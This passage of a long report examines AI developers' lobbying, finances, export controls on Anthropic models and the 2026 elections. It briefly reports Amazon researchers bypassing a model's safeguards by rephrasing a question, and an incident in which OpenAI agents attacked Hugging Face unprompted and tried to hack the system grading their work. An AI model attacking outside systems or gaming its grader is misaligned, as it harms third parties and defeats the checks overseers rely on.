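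A cap on training would have a less obvious effect. Anthropic spent $2.4 billion on serving customers in the first half of 2026, and Kahn puts its computing costs for research and development at $9.7 billion. The $9.7 billion may be the total for all computing, since Forlini gives only $5.6 billion for the second quarter. Either way, serving customers accounted for no more than about a quarter of Anthropic's computing costs. If a cap bound every developer equally, each could in principle save most of what it spends on computing. But Anthropic would still owe its minimum payments, so it would save money only if it could sell the idle capacity or use it to serve paying customers. It would also lose much of what justifies its share price. Mowshowitz reads the company's central plan as using its models to improve their successors, and notes its warning that it will lose to rivals if that plan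 fails.

### What Anthropic tells shareholders about its politics

Anthropic gives both lawmakers and shareholders alarming predictions, while other companies sometimes give shareholders calmer ones. According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, the company's prospectus includes the possibility of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Anthropic says its models write a growing share of its code and do part of its safety research, so a misaligned model (one that pursues aims its developers did not intend) could corrupt that work. It adds that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe.

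Mowshowitz thinks the company played the danger down. He says it mentioned extinction only briefly, tried to sound as normal as possible, and underplayed what it would give up for safety. Nolan compares the prospectus with other companies' filings, while Mowshowitz compares it with what Anthropic's leaders say elsewhere, so both descriptions can be fair. The important point for judging Anthropic's lobbying is that it put the claim in a document it can be sued over.

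Anthropic also warns that its advocacy could cost shareholders money. It says its positions on safety and regulation could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety*). Officials might investigate the company, apply rules to it selectively, or treat it worse in contracts and in visa decisions for its staff. Anthropic says it has supported political groups and expects to continue doing so.

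In February 2026 the president ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company refused to let the military use them for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then labeled the company a supply chain risk. A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but a divided appeals panel upheld the label in September, and Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case. The company says in its prospectus that it may lose material revenue because of these events, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026).

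It also sees a danger in the laws it favors. According to *The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026), it tells investors that stricter rules in the United States and other Western countries could let competitors elsewhere innovate and grow faster. A company that privately planned to profit from regulation would have little reason to disclose the plan, but it would also want to avoid being sued for omitting it.

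### Export controls on a model

On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The ban covered foreigners inside the United States as well as abroad, according to Fortune (2026), and Anthropic switched both models off for everyone to ensure it complied. The law firm Greenberg Traurig described the ban as the first known use of US export controls of this kind.

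Officials worried that users could bypass Fable's safeguards and get help finding software vulnerabilities. Anthropic called the problem minor and said that rival models could find the same flaws without a bypass. Dozens of security executives signed a letter saying that any model able to write secure code could also find such flaws. Roytburg (2026, *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem*) noted that companies also used the models to find holes in their own software, so the ban hurt defenders too. According to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, Anthropic sent technical staff to Washington, the government relented at the end of June, and access returned on July 1 under an agreement between the two.

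The lost sales were probably modest. Anthropic earned about $127 million a day that quarter. If the two models would have brought in a quarter of that, 19 days offline cost about $600 million, and less where customers switched to older models, which stayed available. Anthropic still had to pay its suppliers during that time. Miami Herald's *Anthropic ban forces investor rethink of political risk* raised the larger concern that the US government, which had regulated AI chips for years, could now cut a developer off from its customers abroad.

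None of the safety laws Anthropic had supported could have done this. SB 53 and the RAISE Act give officials no power to take a model off the market. A developer might conclude that clear statutes are safer for its business than officials' discretion, which would give Anthropic a financial reason to want legislation. But the episode came too late to explain its earlier support.

### Law by law

| Law or proposal | OpenAI | Anthropic |
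|---|---|---|
| California's SB 1047, vetoed in September 2024 | Opposed it in August 2024 | Asked for changes in July 2024, then judged in August that its benefits likely outweighed its costs |
| European Union code of practice, July 2025 | Signed | Signed |
| Federal preemption | Asked in March 2025 for relief from state laws on frontier models | Opposed a ten-year moratorium on state laws in June 2025 |
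| California's SB 53, signed in September 2025 | Asked in August 2025 to let federal or EU commitments count as compliance | Endorsed it on September 8, 2025 |
| New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 | Welcomed it and called for a federal law | Welcomed it and called for a federal law |
| Illinois bill limiting developers' liability, April 2026 | Supported it | Opposed it |

OpenAI and Anthropic were closer on SB 1047 than they appear in the table. OpenAI argued that Congress should handle the risks the bill addressed. Anthropic objected that the state could seek large penalties before any harm had occurred, when nobody yet knew which safety practices worked. It preferred to hold developers responsible for catastrophes they caused. In a 2026 essay, Amodei explained Anthropic's early caution in similar terms, writing that in 2023 and 2024 it was unclear what form the risks would take,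 so laws written too soon might have been useless.

OpenAI never formally opposed SB 53, and it praised the law after Governor Newsom signed it. Its conduct during the debate drew more criticism than its position. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group that backed the bill, said in October 2025 that OpenAI had subpoenaed his private messages about the bill. OpenAI said it wanted to know whether Musk, its opponent in a lawsuit, was funding its critics.

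Anthropic has not supported every bill either. In June 2025 its co-founder Jack Clark worried that the RAISE Act was too broad and might burden smaller developers. The version Governor Hochul signed was narrower.

Both companies want one federal standard, and Anthropic accepts that this standard could replace state laws. They differ on what should happen until Congress acts. In March 2025 OpenAI proposed protecting developers from state rules on frontier model security if they worked voluntarily with a federal body. That June, Amodei argued in *The New York Times* that a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws was too blunt, and proposed a federal transparency law that could then supersede state laws. This disagreement involves little money if state laws stay as mild as SB 53, but potentially a lot if some state goes further.

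Their clearest split is over liability. The Illinois bill would have protected developers from lawsuits over disasters that killed at least 100 people or caused $1 billion in damage, if they had published safety reports and had not acted intentionally or recklessly. OpenAI supported it as a way to reduce serious risks while still letting people use the technology. Anthropic said good transparency laws should not free companies from accountability. The bill's protection would have been just as valuable to Anthropic, which told investors six months later that it might be unable to insure against such a disaster. Financial interests therefore don't obviously explain the disagreement.

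### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when an industry bends regulation to its own advantage. In October 2025 Sacks accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fearmongering". He also blamed the company for a wave of state bills that he said were hurting start-ups. Legis1 reported the capture accusation alongside Anthropic's growing lobbying.

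Amodei replied a week later that managing AI's effects on society should be "a matter of policy over politics" and that Anthropic shared the administration's goals. He defended SB 53 by saying it exempted developers below its revenue threshold, and added that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers.

Sacks's charge against Anthropic is weak in the case of SB 53. Even a compliance bill of $20 million a year would be only about 0.03 percent of Anthropic's revenue and 0.05 percent of OpenAI's at their recent pace, and few of the companies just over the law's threshold threaten Anthropic. The charge is stronger for export limits on chips, which Anthropic also supports and which hold back Chinese competitors. But Sacks was complaining about state laws, and Anthropic gave up revenue when it stopped serving Chinese-owned companies.

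A reputation for safety might also help Anthropic sell software or recruit researchers, regardless of what any law costs its rivals. That advantage is harder to rule out, and it could coexist with sincere concern. Leicht makes a different criticism in *Anthropic Against Itself*, arguing that frontier developers can give the public early warnings that nobody else can, but that Anthropic's campaigns for particular policies make its warnings easier to dismiss as lobbying.

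If Anthropic was trying to capture regulators, it failed. By the end of June 2026 the federal government had stopped buying its products, labeled it a security risk and taken its best models offline for almost three weeks. This doesn't prove good faith, because a company can try to capture regulators and fail. It does show that Anthropic's position hurt the company, and that Anthropic kept to it after the harm had become clear.

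### Beliefs, customers and cash

Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly because they disagreed with its direction, and started their own company in 2021. Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10 and 25 percent, according to Nolan. Altman has expressed similar fears, signing a statement that ranked extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. In May 2023 he told senators that the government should license powerful models. Two years later he told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous.

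Financial exposure may have contributed to that change by hardening a position that OpenAI was already moving toward. Most of the contracts on PitchBook's list date from after his second appearance, but OpenAI had announced Stargate, a $500 billion data-center project, in January 2025, so it already knew how much money it would need. However, OpenAI had opposed SB 1047 in 2024, before any of these deals, and a new administration hostile to AI regulation had since taken office.

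Anthropic's obligations rose just as steeply, but it made no similar reversal. It signed with Microsoft in November 2025, Google in March 2026, Amazon in April and SpaceX from May, and during that period it opposed the Illinois liability shield. It did loosen its own safety policy on February 24, 2026, when it dropped a promise to pause development if its safeguards fell behind. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* notes that the company had raised $30 billion that month. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said unilateral promises made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". The company loosened a promise that bound only itself while still supporting laws that would bind everyone. Either sincere concern about safety or fear of losing ground would lead a company to do this.

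The companies' different customers explain part of the difference in their politics. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) attributes Anthropic's lead to its early focus on businesses, and about 80 percent of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from companies that pay by use. OpenAI has about 910 million nonpaying users. Many state bills concern chatbots and children, and these matter much more to a consumer company, so OpenAI has more to gain from preemption. Customers explain less about positions on frontier safety laws. Microsoft also sells mainly to businesses, but its lobbyists were among those pressing senators for the ten-year moratorium, the *Financial Times* reported in June 2025.

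The companies' cash positions fit the theory today, since OpenAI is losing money and has a larger bill relative to its sales. But they don't explain Anthropic's earlier support for regulation well. Anthropic was much smaller and had far less revenue when it gave SB 1047 qualified support, and it endorsed SB 53 before it had the cash to absorb a serious setback.

The remaining factor is leadership, and few people can overrule Anthropic's leaders. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company and choose most of its board. The seven founders share a special class of stock that carries 50.1 percent of the votes on most other matters. Mowshowitz notes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, which he thinks serves good corporate governance more than AI safety. New shareholders who dislike the company's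 politics can sell their shares but can't vote the founders out.

OpenAI's formal structure looks similar because a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the company's directors. But the foundation also owns about a quarter of OpenAI, so its wealth rises with the share price, while Anthropic's trustees have no such interest. OpenAI's experience also suggests that formal control can give a board less power than it appears to. In November 2023, its nonprofit board dismissed Altman, then took him back within five days under pressure from staff and investors.

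Both companies' leaders therefore have unusual freedom to follow their own convictions. Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that promotes AI safeguards, though the money cannot be used to influence federal races, according to Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections*. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped fund a super PAC on the other side.

### Shareholders with policies of their own

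Amazon, Google and Microsoft have each invested in Anthropic, sell it computing, buy its models and compete with it. All three had lobbyists working for the moratorium that Anthropic opposed, according to the same *Financial Times* report. Investing in Anthropic did not lead them to share its views. Their stakes also gave them little power to change those views, because strategic partners mainly hold non-voting Anthropic stock.

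The three clouds' contracts may make them patient with Anthropic's politics. If Anthropic lost sales because of its politics, the clouds' shares in it would lose some value, but they would still collect their $276.2 billion of minimum payments as long as Anthropic could pay. Nvidia has less of this protection because it sells chips mostly to the clouds. Jensen Huang has criticized Anthropic's warnings more openly than any of Anthropic's other large investors have.

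Amazon owns a stake in both developers. It had invested about $8 billion in Anthropic, with up to $25 billion more promised, and in February 2026 it agreed to invest $50 billion in OpenAI, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Flags Microsoft as a ‘Risk Factor’ Ahead of Potential IPO*. Press reports also said Amazon played a part in the June export controls. According to those reports, Amazon researchers got around Fable's safeguards by rephrasing a question, and the company took the finding to the White House. Some accounts say it told Anthropic first.

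Roytburg found analysts divided over why Amazon would do this to Anthropic, which had supplied more than half of Amazon's record profit in the previous quarter. The researchers may simply have been alarmed. Amazon also sells competing models, and one analyst thought it would lose little if the leading company ran into trouble. If the reports are right, Amazon spoke up even though its shares in Anthropic gave it a strong reason to keep quiet.

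## The campaign to override state AI laws

Amazon, Google and Microsoft lobbied for the ten-year moratorium on state AI laws that Anthropic opposed. The moratorium failed, and its supporters turned to an executive order, new bills and the 2026 elections. Super PACs, which can spend without limit, must name their donors, while lobbying law requires much less disclosure. Super PAC donor records are therefore the best available evidence of whether companies with heavy data-center debts are paying for the fight against AI rules.

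### Two defeats in Congress and an executive order

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. In the Senate, Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, negotiated a shorter version of the ban with Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican who wanted to protect her state's laws on children and performers. Blackburn abandoned the deal almost immediately. She told the government technology news site MeriTalk that the text could let large technology companies "continue to exploit kids, creators, and conservatives". She wanted Congress to pass its own protections before blocking state ones.

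Blackburn then joined Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, to remove the moratorium. The Senate voted 99 to 1 on July 1 to strike it, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*. Only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted to keep it. The margin overstates the opposition, because Cruz voted to strike the text after his compromise collapsed. The law blog Inside Privacy described the moratorium as dead only "for now".

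Republican leaders tried again that autumn, at President Trump's urging, to block state AI laws through the annual defense bill, the same bill from which they dropped the GAIN AI Act. They gave up in December. *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill* quotes the Senate majority leader, John Thune, saying the two sides were "kind of dug in". Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who ran an advocacy group opposed to the measure, credited parents, unions and state lawmakers with stopping it. He also helps lead Public First, a network that spent heavily in the 2026 elections.

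On December 11, 2025, Trump signed an executive order on state AI laws. He told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge them in court, asked the Commerce Department to list the ones it considered onerous, and threatened to withhold some broadband money from states with such laws. Because only Congress or a court can override a state law, the order works mainly by making states expect lawsuits and lost grants. California's SB 53 took effect on schedule three weeks later.

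### The 2026 bills

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft of the Great American AI Act. It offers the states' defenders a trade in which AI developers would take on federal duties and some state laws would be blocked for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). The block would cover state rules on developing AI models. Trahan's office said it would override a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

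Industry, labor and civil society groups all objected to the draft. The Institute for Law & AI, a research group, called it the best attempt so far at a federal framework for frontier AI but advised against passing it as written. The institute wanted Congress to override fewer state laws and give federal officials stronger powers. Its commentary appeared a week after the government acted against Anthropic's Fable model. The institute took that action as proof that officials needed a proper statute for such cases.

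In July Obernolte and Trahan turned the part on advanced models into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, with two more sponsors from each party. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte describes it as a risk-based national framework in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). Developers' duties would increase with their size and include independent audits and reports of serious incidents. The sponsors want uniform standards to avoid a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

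The House sent the bill to two committees the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows no further action by September. At the end of that month, News From The States' *'Dumbfounds us all'* (2026) reported that the only AI measure Congress could plausibly pass before the election was a weak one on electricity costs. The bill will lapse if it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027. Democrats won control of the next Congress, according to *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026), so any new attempt will need their leaders' help as well as Trump's signature.

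Both the length and the scope of the override matter to investors. Three years would cover several model releases by a developer such as OpenAI. But a three-year block that began in 2027 would end in 2030, when Meta's first leases at its Hyperion campus would be about a year old and the bonds behind the campus would have 19 years left to run. Such a block would give little protection to a lender worried about state limits on AI.

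### One rulebook or fifty

The industry argues that 50 different sets of rules would slow development and help China, according to *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026). A separate argument is that differing state rules burden small companies more than large ones. Suppose a start-up with $2 million in yearly sales offers software that screens job applicants in ten states, and each state requires its own $40,000 annual review. The start-up would pay $400,000 a year, a fifth of its revenue. A rival with $2 billion in sales would pay the same amount, or 0.02 percent of its revenue. If the ten states accepted a single review, the start-up's bill would fall to $40,000 without any state weakening its rule.

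That is a good argument for making state laws match, and the 2025 moratorium would have helped this start-up. It is much weaker as an argument against the frontier-model laws that have drawn most of the industry's attention. The start-up would have no obligations under SB 53 or New York's RAISE Act, which cover only frontier developers. The June 2026 draft apparently would not help it, because the ten hiring laws regulate how companies use AI, not how they develop models.

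Cantwell argued that states already had useful laws, such as those against robocalls and deepfakes, and that a ban would remove them before Congress had written replacements. States can also try out rules that Congress might later copy. *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), a comparison by the Washington research institute CSIS, calls them "laboratories of democracy" for this reason, but it also finds that they disagree on key definitions and on whom their laws should cover. Those disagreements cause the extra cost to companies. New York's amendments to the RAISE Act settled some of these differences.

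Most of this dispute is about who should write the rules. People who want strict national rules and people who want none can both support preempting state laws, but they will disagree about what should replace them.

### What a lobbying form shows

Companies and lobbying firms that try to influence federal officials must report on their work every quarter. Each report lists the client, the lobbyists, the bodies they contacted, the bills or subjects they discussed and a rounded total of the money involved. The reports do not show the spending per subject or the side taken, so if OpenAI and Anthropic lobbied on opposite sides of a bill, their entries for it could be identical.

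The forms have no category for AI either. Filers choose a broad heading, such as taxes or defense, and mention AI in a free-text box. In *Generative Influence*, Tanglis and O'Grady (2026) searched those boxes for references to artificial intelligence, autonomous vehicles or data centers. They work for Public Citizen, a consumer group that opposes preemption. They found 3,570 people who lobbied on these subjects at least once in 2025, or 26 percent of all federal lobbyists, up from 1,332, or 11 percent, in 2022. The number who mentioned data centers rose from 68 to 406 over the same period.

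The count includes lobbyists who mentioned AI in only one quarter as well as those who worked on little else. Some of the growth probably comes from companies that now describe old concerns as AI issues. The search also misses some lobbyists, such as one who worked on data centers but wrote "energy infrastructure". It can't distinguish lobbyists who supported state laws from those who opposed them, though 82 percent of the 6,110 lobbyist-client pairings involved a corporation or a corporate trade group.

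The number of AI lobbyists a company has is a poor measure of how much it has at stake in AI. Microsoft had 63, Meta 55 and Amazon 48, but Intuit, which makes tax software, had 51. Oracle, with more than $100 billion of debt, had 30, the same as Netflix. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm, had 42, while Nvidia had 28. No neocloud or private credit firm was among the 31 clients with the most AI lobbyists.

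### Leading the Future, Meta and Public First

Leading the Future began in August 2025 with a promise of $100 million. Fortune (2025) reported that it would support friendly candidates in both parties and oppose politicians it saw as holding the industry back. Its organizers copied Fairshake, a super PAC that the cryptocurrency industry had used to frighten its critics in Congress, and the two groups share a strategist. Leading the Future's organizers want one federal framework that overrides stricter state laws. Think Big, the network's Democratic arm, and American Mission, its Republican arm, buy most of the advertising.

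The network had raised $80.8 million by December 2026, according to Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, a page that compiles its election filings. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, gave $25 million each. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife, Anna, gave $12.5 million each. Together, the four supplied 93 percent of the money. The investor Ron Conway gave $500,000, and the AI search company Perplexity $100,000.

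In February 2026 the network announced fundraising of more than $125 million, while its filings for 2025 showed $50.1 million, according to Axios' *The AI influence network's power players* (2026). The larger figure includes affiliated nonprofit groups, as NOTUS (2026) explained, and may also include pledges. One of these groups, Build American AI, doesn't have to name its donors.

Meta set up its own political committees for state elections. It put $45 million into American Technology Excellence and $20 million into a committee for California, according to *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections*, an online tracker. Two smaller committees worked in Texas and Illinois. By June 2026 Meta's committees had spent only $1.9 million of the $65 million, so most of it served as a warning to state politicians.

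The rival network, Public First, supports stronger safeguards. It too has an arm for each party, the Jobs and Democracy PAC for Democrats and Defending Our Values for Republicans. Anthropic gave $20 million to its parent organization, the nonprofit Public First Action, and was that group's only disclosed donor in April, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million to the super PACs, and other Anthropic staff gave about $2.2 million, nearly all of it in four days in early June (Citation Needed's *Public First*).

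The ban on spending Anthropic's gift on federal races may matter less than it sounds. *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections* puts the nonprofit's money from undisclosed sources at another $30 million. If Anthropic's $20 million pays for policy work that the nonprofit would have done anyway, the nonprofit can spend more of the other $30 million on elections.

| Network | Disclosed money | Spent on elections |
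|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | $80.8 million | $37.6 million |
| Public First | $12.9 million to its super PACs, $20 million from Anthropic to its nonprofit | $23.3 million |
| Meta's committees | $65 million | $1.9 million by June 2026 |

Public First's super PACs spent about $10 million more than their disclosed contributions. Committees report large advertising purchases within a day or two and name their donors later, which may explain part of the gap.

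Donors can also conceal their identities by giving through a company. Delaware lets people form one without publicly naming its owners, so a filing may identify only the company. The Intercept's *Who’s Spending in Your Congressional Election?* (2026) describes a seven-month-old Delaware organization that bought $5 million of advertisements in Michigan's Democratic Senate primary. The advertisements favored the candidate preferred by a pro-Israel lobbying group and had no known connection to AI, but the AI networks can get the same secrecy from their nonprofits. Public Citizen's *Corporate Supremacist Super PACs* (2026) notes that business groups such as the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, whose members include Meta and Microsoft, can also conceal who pays for their political work.

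### The Bores primary

Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who co-wrote the RAISE Act, ran for Congress in New York City in 2026. Leading the Future made him its main target. Its Democratic arm spent $8.2 million against him, more than a fifth of the network's election spending. Public First's Democratic arm spent $13.2 million supporting him. *AI super PACs lost their biggest general election bet of the midterms* (Stan, 2026) puts that support at about $15 million.

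Bores came second in the Democratic primary on June 23. The industry had spent money to defeat him, but the winner, Micah Lasher, also supported regulation and had campaigned on AI safety. Public First outspent its opponents by more than three to two and still lost, so it is hard to conclude that either side's money had much effect.

Leading the Future may have cared more about deterring other legislators like Bores than about this seat. State legislators who hope to reach Congress now know that writing an AI law could bring $8 million of hostile advertising. Any deterrent effect is hard to measure, because nobody can count the bills that legislators decide not to write. The primary also brought the industry a lot of bad publicity, and *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) suggests that it pushed the super PACs into the background. The two networks had put $50.7 million into primaries,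 but by late October only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general elections.

### The November results

The AI industry's largest spending on a competitive race in November was in South Carolina, where groups tied to Leading the Future backed the Republican Senate candidate, Darline Graham. Totals for their spending range from $4.1 million to $5.2 million, probably because only some include her primary. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, who called her "Data Center Darline," won. Stan reported that voters also rejected data centers in 40 of 41 ballot measures that night.

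Public First's results were mixed. It spent $600,000 against Gabe Evans, a Colorado Republican who lost his House seat. But *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) reports that the Alabama Republican it had backed with $960,000 in his primary lost in November. Most Republicans backed by either network lost. Democrats did well nearly everywhere, so these defeats are weak evidence of what AI money can do in an ordinary year. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

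*How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) gives a total of $250 million in spending, but crypto accounts for $170 million of it. Reports that quote the full amount can make the AI campaign look three times its size. The remaining $80 million or so for AI is close to Stan's $79 million, though both figures come from the same tracker. Leading the Future and Public First together spent about $61 million of the AI total, and smaller groups spent the rest.

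The combined results are even more misleading. The two industries' super PACs lost nine of the twelve competitive races that news organizations had called by the day after the election, spending $74.7 million on the losing side and $28.3 million on the winning side. But crypto spent more than $64 million of the losing money on a single Senate race in Ohio. Without Ohio, the two industries spent less than $11 million on losers, well under what they spent on winners.

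Public Citizen's *Corporate Supremacist Super PACs Drive $500 Million Midterm Spending Surge* (2026) has the same problem. It gives a total of $294 million for crypto, technology and online betting companies up to March, but only $60 million of that came from technology and AI companies.

### Who paid, sorted by what they own

The main donors to the campaign against AI rules rank differently by donation than by data center debt. If debt drove opposition to the rules, the companies that owe the most should have given the most.

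| What the donor holds | Donors | Disclosed giving |
|---|---|---|
| Venture shares | Andreessen, Horowitz and Conway | $50.5 million to Leading the Future |
| Shares in a developer | The Brockmans (OpenAI), with Perplexity | $25.1 million to Leading the Future |
| Shares in a developer | Anthropic, Amodei and staff | $23.2 million to Public First and its nonprofit |
| Data centers, AI models and social networks | Meta | $65 million to its own committees |
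| Chip sales | Nvidia and AMD not among the main donors | None listed |
| Data-center debt | CoreWeave, Oracle and Blue Owl not among the main donors | None listed |

The venture investors and the Brockmans account for about $75 million of Leading the Future's $80.8 million. Even if all the rest had come from companies that borrow to build data centers, those companies' share would be about 7 percent.

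Meta is the exception, with more than $400 billion of contracts and future leases and more donations than any other single donor. But it can pay for these commitments largely from advertising, and it borrows from a much stronger position than CoreWeave or Oracle. Millions of teenagers use its social networks and chatbots, which gives it a reason unrelated to data centers to fight state legislators. It announced its first committee in August 2025, two months before the Hyperion financing closed.

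Adjusting donations for the size of each company's commitments doesn't support the theory either. Meta gave about $155 for every million dollars of its commitments. Anthropic, which owes its suppliers about $900 billion, gave $22 per million to the opposing network. CoreWeave, the most exposed of the big borrowers, is not among the named donors to either network.

Venture investors have a good financial reason to fund the campaign. In the earlier example, the start-up that screens job applicants would save $360,000 a year if ten states accepted a single review, which is too little to justify hiring a team of lobbyists. For an investor with shares in 300 such companies, the savings would total $108 million a year across all of them, so a $25 million donation could make sense even with modest odds of success. Venture investors also make most of their money from a few companies that grow enormously,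 so a rule that limits growth hurts them more than it does a lender.

Political habit may matter as much as financial exposure to AI infrastructure. Andreessen Horowitz was among the largest donors to Fairshake, a crypto super PAC that had nothing to do with data centers. The firm's founders have argued against AI regulation for years and may simply believe it is harmful.

Debt could still influence the campaign indirectly, through OpenAI's shareholders. Brockman and Andreessen Horowitz both own shares in the company, and its large fixed bills may make its shareholders more opposed to limits than its creditors are. However, Anthropic's owners are in a similar position, and they have funded the opposing network.

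The companies with the most debt might prefer to let others pay for the campaign. CoreWeave and Nvidia would benefit from a federal override whoever financed it, and a listed company must consider its shareholders and customers before attacking a politician. The companies may also have given to the nonprofits in secret. Leading the Future claimed about $75 million more for 2025 than its super PAC reported. If data-center borrowers had supplied all of that difference, they would have matched what the Brockmans, Andreessen and Horowitz gave openly. They are unlikely to have supplied it all, since part of it was probably pledges that the named donors paid in 2026.

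Borrowers had a more direct interest in local fights over data centers, because those fights can delay the rent that repays their loans. In October 2026 Leading the Future's organizers created Building the Future, a super PAC for candidates who support data centers. It spent $2.5 million and got its money from the same core donors as the rest of the network, chiefly Andreessen Horowitz's founders and the Brockmans.

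## The September 2026 call to slow AI development

In September 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed with Anthropic's Dario Amodei that the industry should slow the development of its most advanced models. A month later OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was one of the main donors to a super PAC for candidates who support data centers. A developer can hold both positions, because it can want more data centers to run existing models and still want slower work on new ones. Investors had to guess within hours who would lose from a slowdown, and the share prices of September 14 are a rare check on what company filings suggest.

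### What the employees and Amodei asked for

The September call followed a July 28 letter titled "Pacing the Frontier", signed by 1,134 employees of AI companies. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development, meaning the use of AI to build the next generation of AI. *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) lists Amodei among the signatories, along with OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, and Google's head of AI safety, Anca Dragan. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter. It asked only that governments and companies be able to slow development later, so the companies gave up nothing by endorsing it.

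Amodei went further on September 12 in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), giving two reasons for acting now. The first was that AI had been improving much faster since the summer because it was increasingly helping to build its successors. The second was an incident that alarmed him, in which a group of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked. The agents also tried to hack the system that was grading their work. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

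In 2023 he had seen little sense in a pause, because models were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. He now thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. By pacing he meant that companies should take enough time to make each model safe, and that outside evaluators should confirm they had. He was not calling for a halt to training.

| Step | Who has to act | What had happened by early December 2026 |
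|---|---|---|
| Give outside evaluators the access that employees have | Each developer | Anthropic had begun, and OpenAI had promised to |
| Agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress | Developers in democratic countries, with their governments' support | No US law limited the speed of progress |
| Coordinate with authoritarian governments | The United States, China and others | The White House had taken steps toward a hotline with China for reporting incidents |

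Nothing in the plan legally binds developers. Anthropic's promise on evaluators is voluntary, and the company can withdraw it, as it did in February with an earlier promise to pause if its safeguards fell behind. Amodei compared the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Karpf (2026), who studies political communication, replied in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that bank supervisors have an effect only because the government can impose serious penalties. Karpf is right about the difference, since an evaluator whom Anthropic invites in can embarrass the company but can't fine it.

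Amodei also wrote that some useful forms of coordination between companies are "legally challenging". He was presumably referring to antitrust law, which prohibits competitors from agreeing to restrict what they produce. Developers that wanted to slow down together might therefore need the government's permission.

In November, Amodei (2026) turned from promises to legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent AI from fully automating its own improvement, and pacing of the most advanced models. California's SB 53 already requires some risk assessment. The speed limit would be new, and it would restrict what Anthropic is trying to do, since the company uses its models to help build their successors.

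### Who agreed

Altman replied the same day. *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026) quotes him as writing that "we need to pace the frontier" and that OpenAI would also give independent evaluators employee-like access. Elon Musk agreed. According to *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (Trent, 2026), so did Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind.

Musk could both lose and gain financially from a slowdown. His company SpaceX rents computing power to Anthropic, and a slowdown could shrink those deals. He also develops models that compete with Anthropic's and OpenAI's, and those companies would be easier to catch if they slowed down.

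Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, was the most prominent opponent. On September 14 he praised the courage of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had just resigned, warning that AI could kill everyone. But he said the current panic presented a false choice between rapid innovation and safety, and he agreed with a suggestion that the calls for a slowdown had complicated motives, according to the Chinese business news outlet Yicai (2026). The next day, at a San Francisco conference where Amodei repeated his case, Huang advised, "Run as fast as you can," according to a *Guardian* report relayed in Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026). He had taken the same position before Nvidia began guaranteeing its customers' debts on a large scale.

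President Trump played down the need for his administration to check AI development and said he worried about America losing its edge over China. Trent, a blogger, wrote that the word "frontier" in Amodei's title "sounds like statesmanship and functions like a moat". David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, made much the same charge against Anthropic in October 2025.

The cloud companies' spending plans are better evidence of their stance than their statements. Amazon kept to its plans in October. Microsoft trimmed its forecast because suppliers were late, not because developers had promised to slow down.

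### How an event study works

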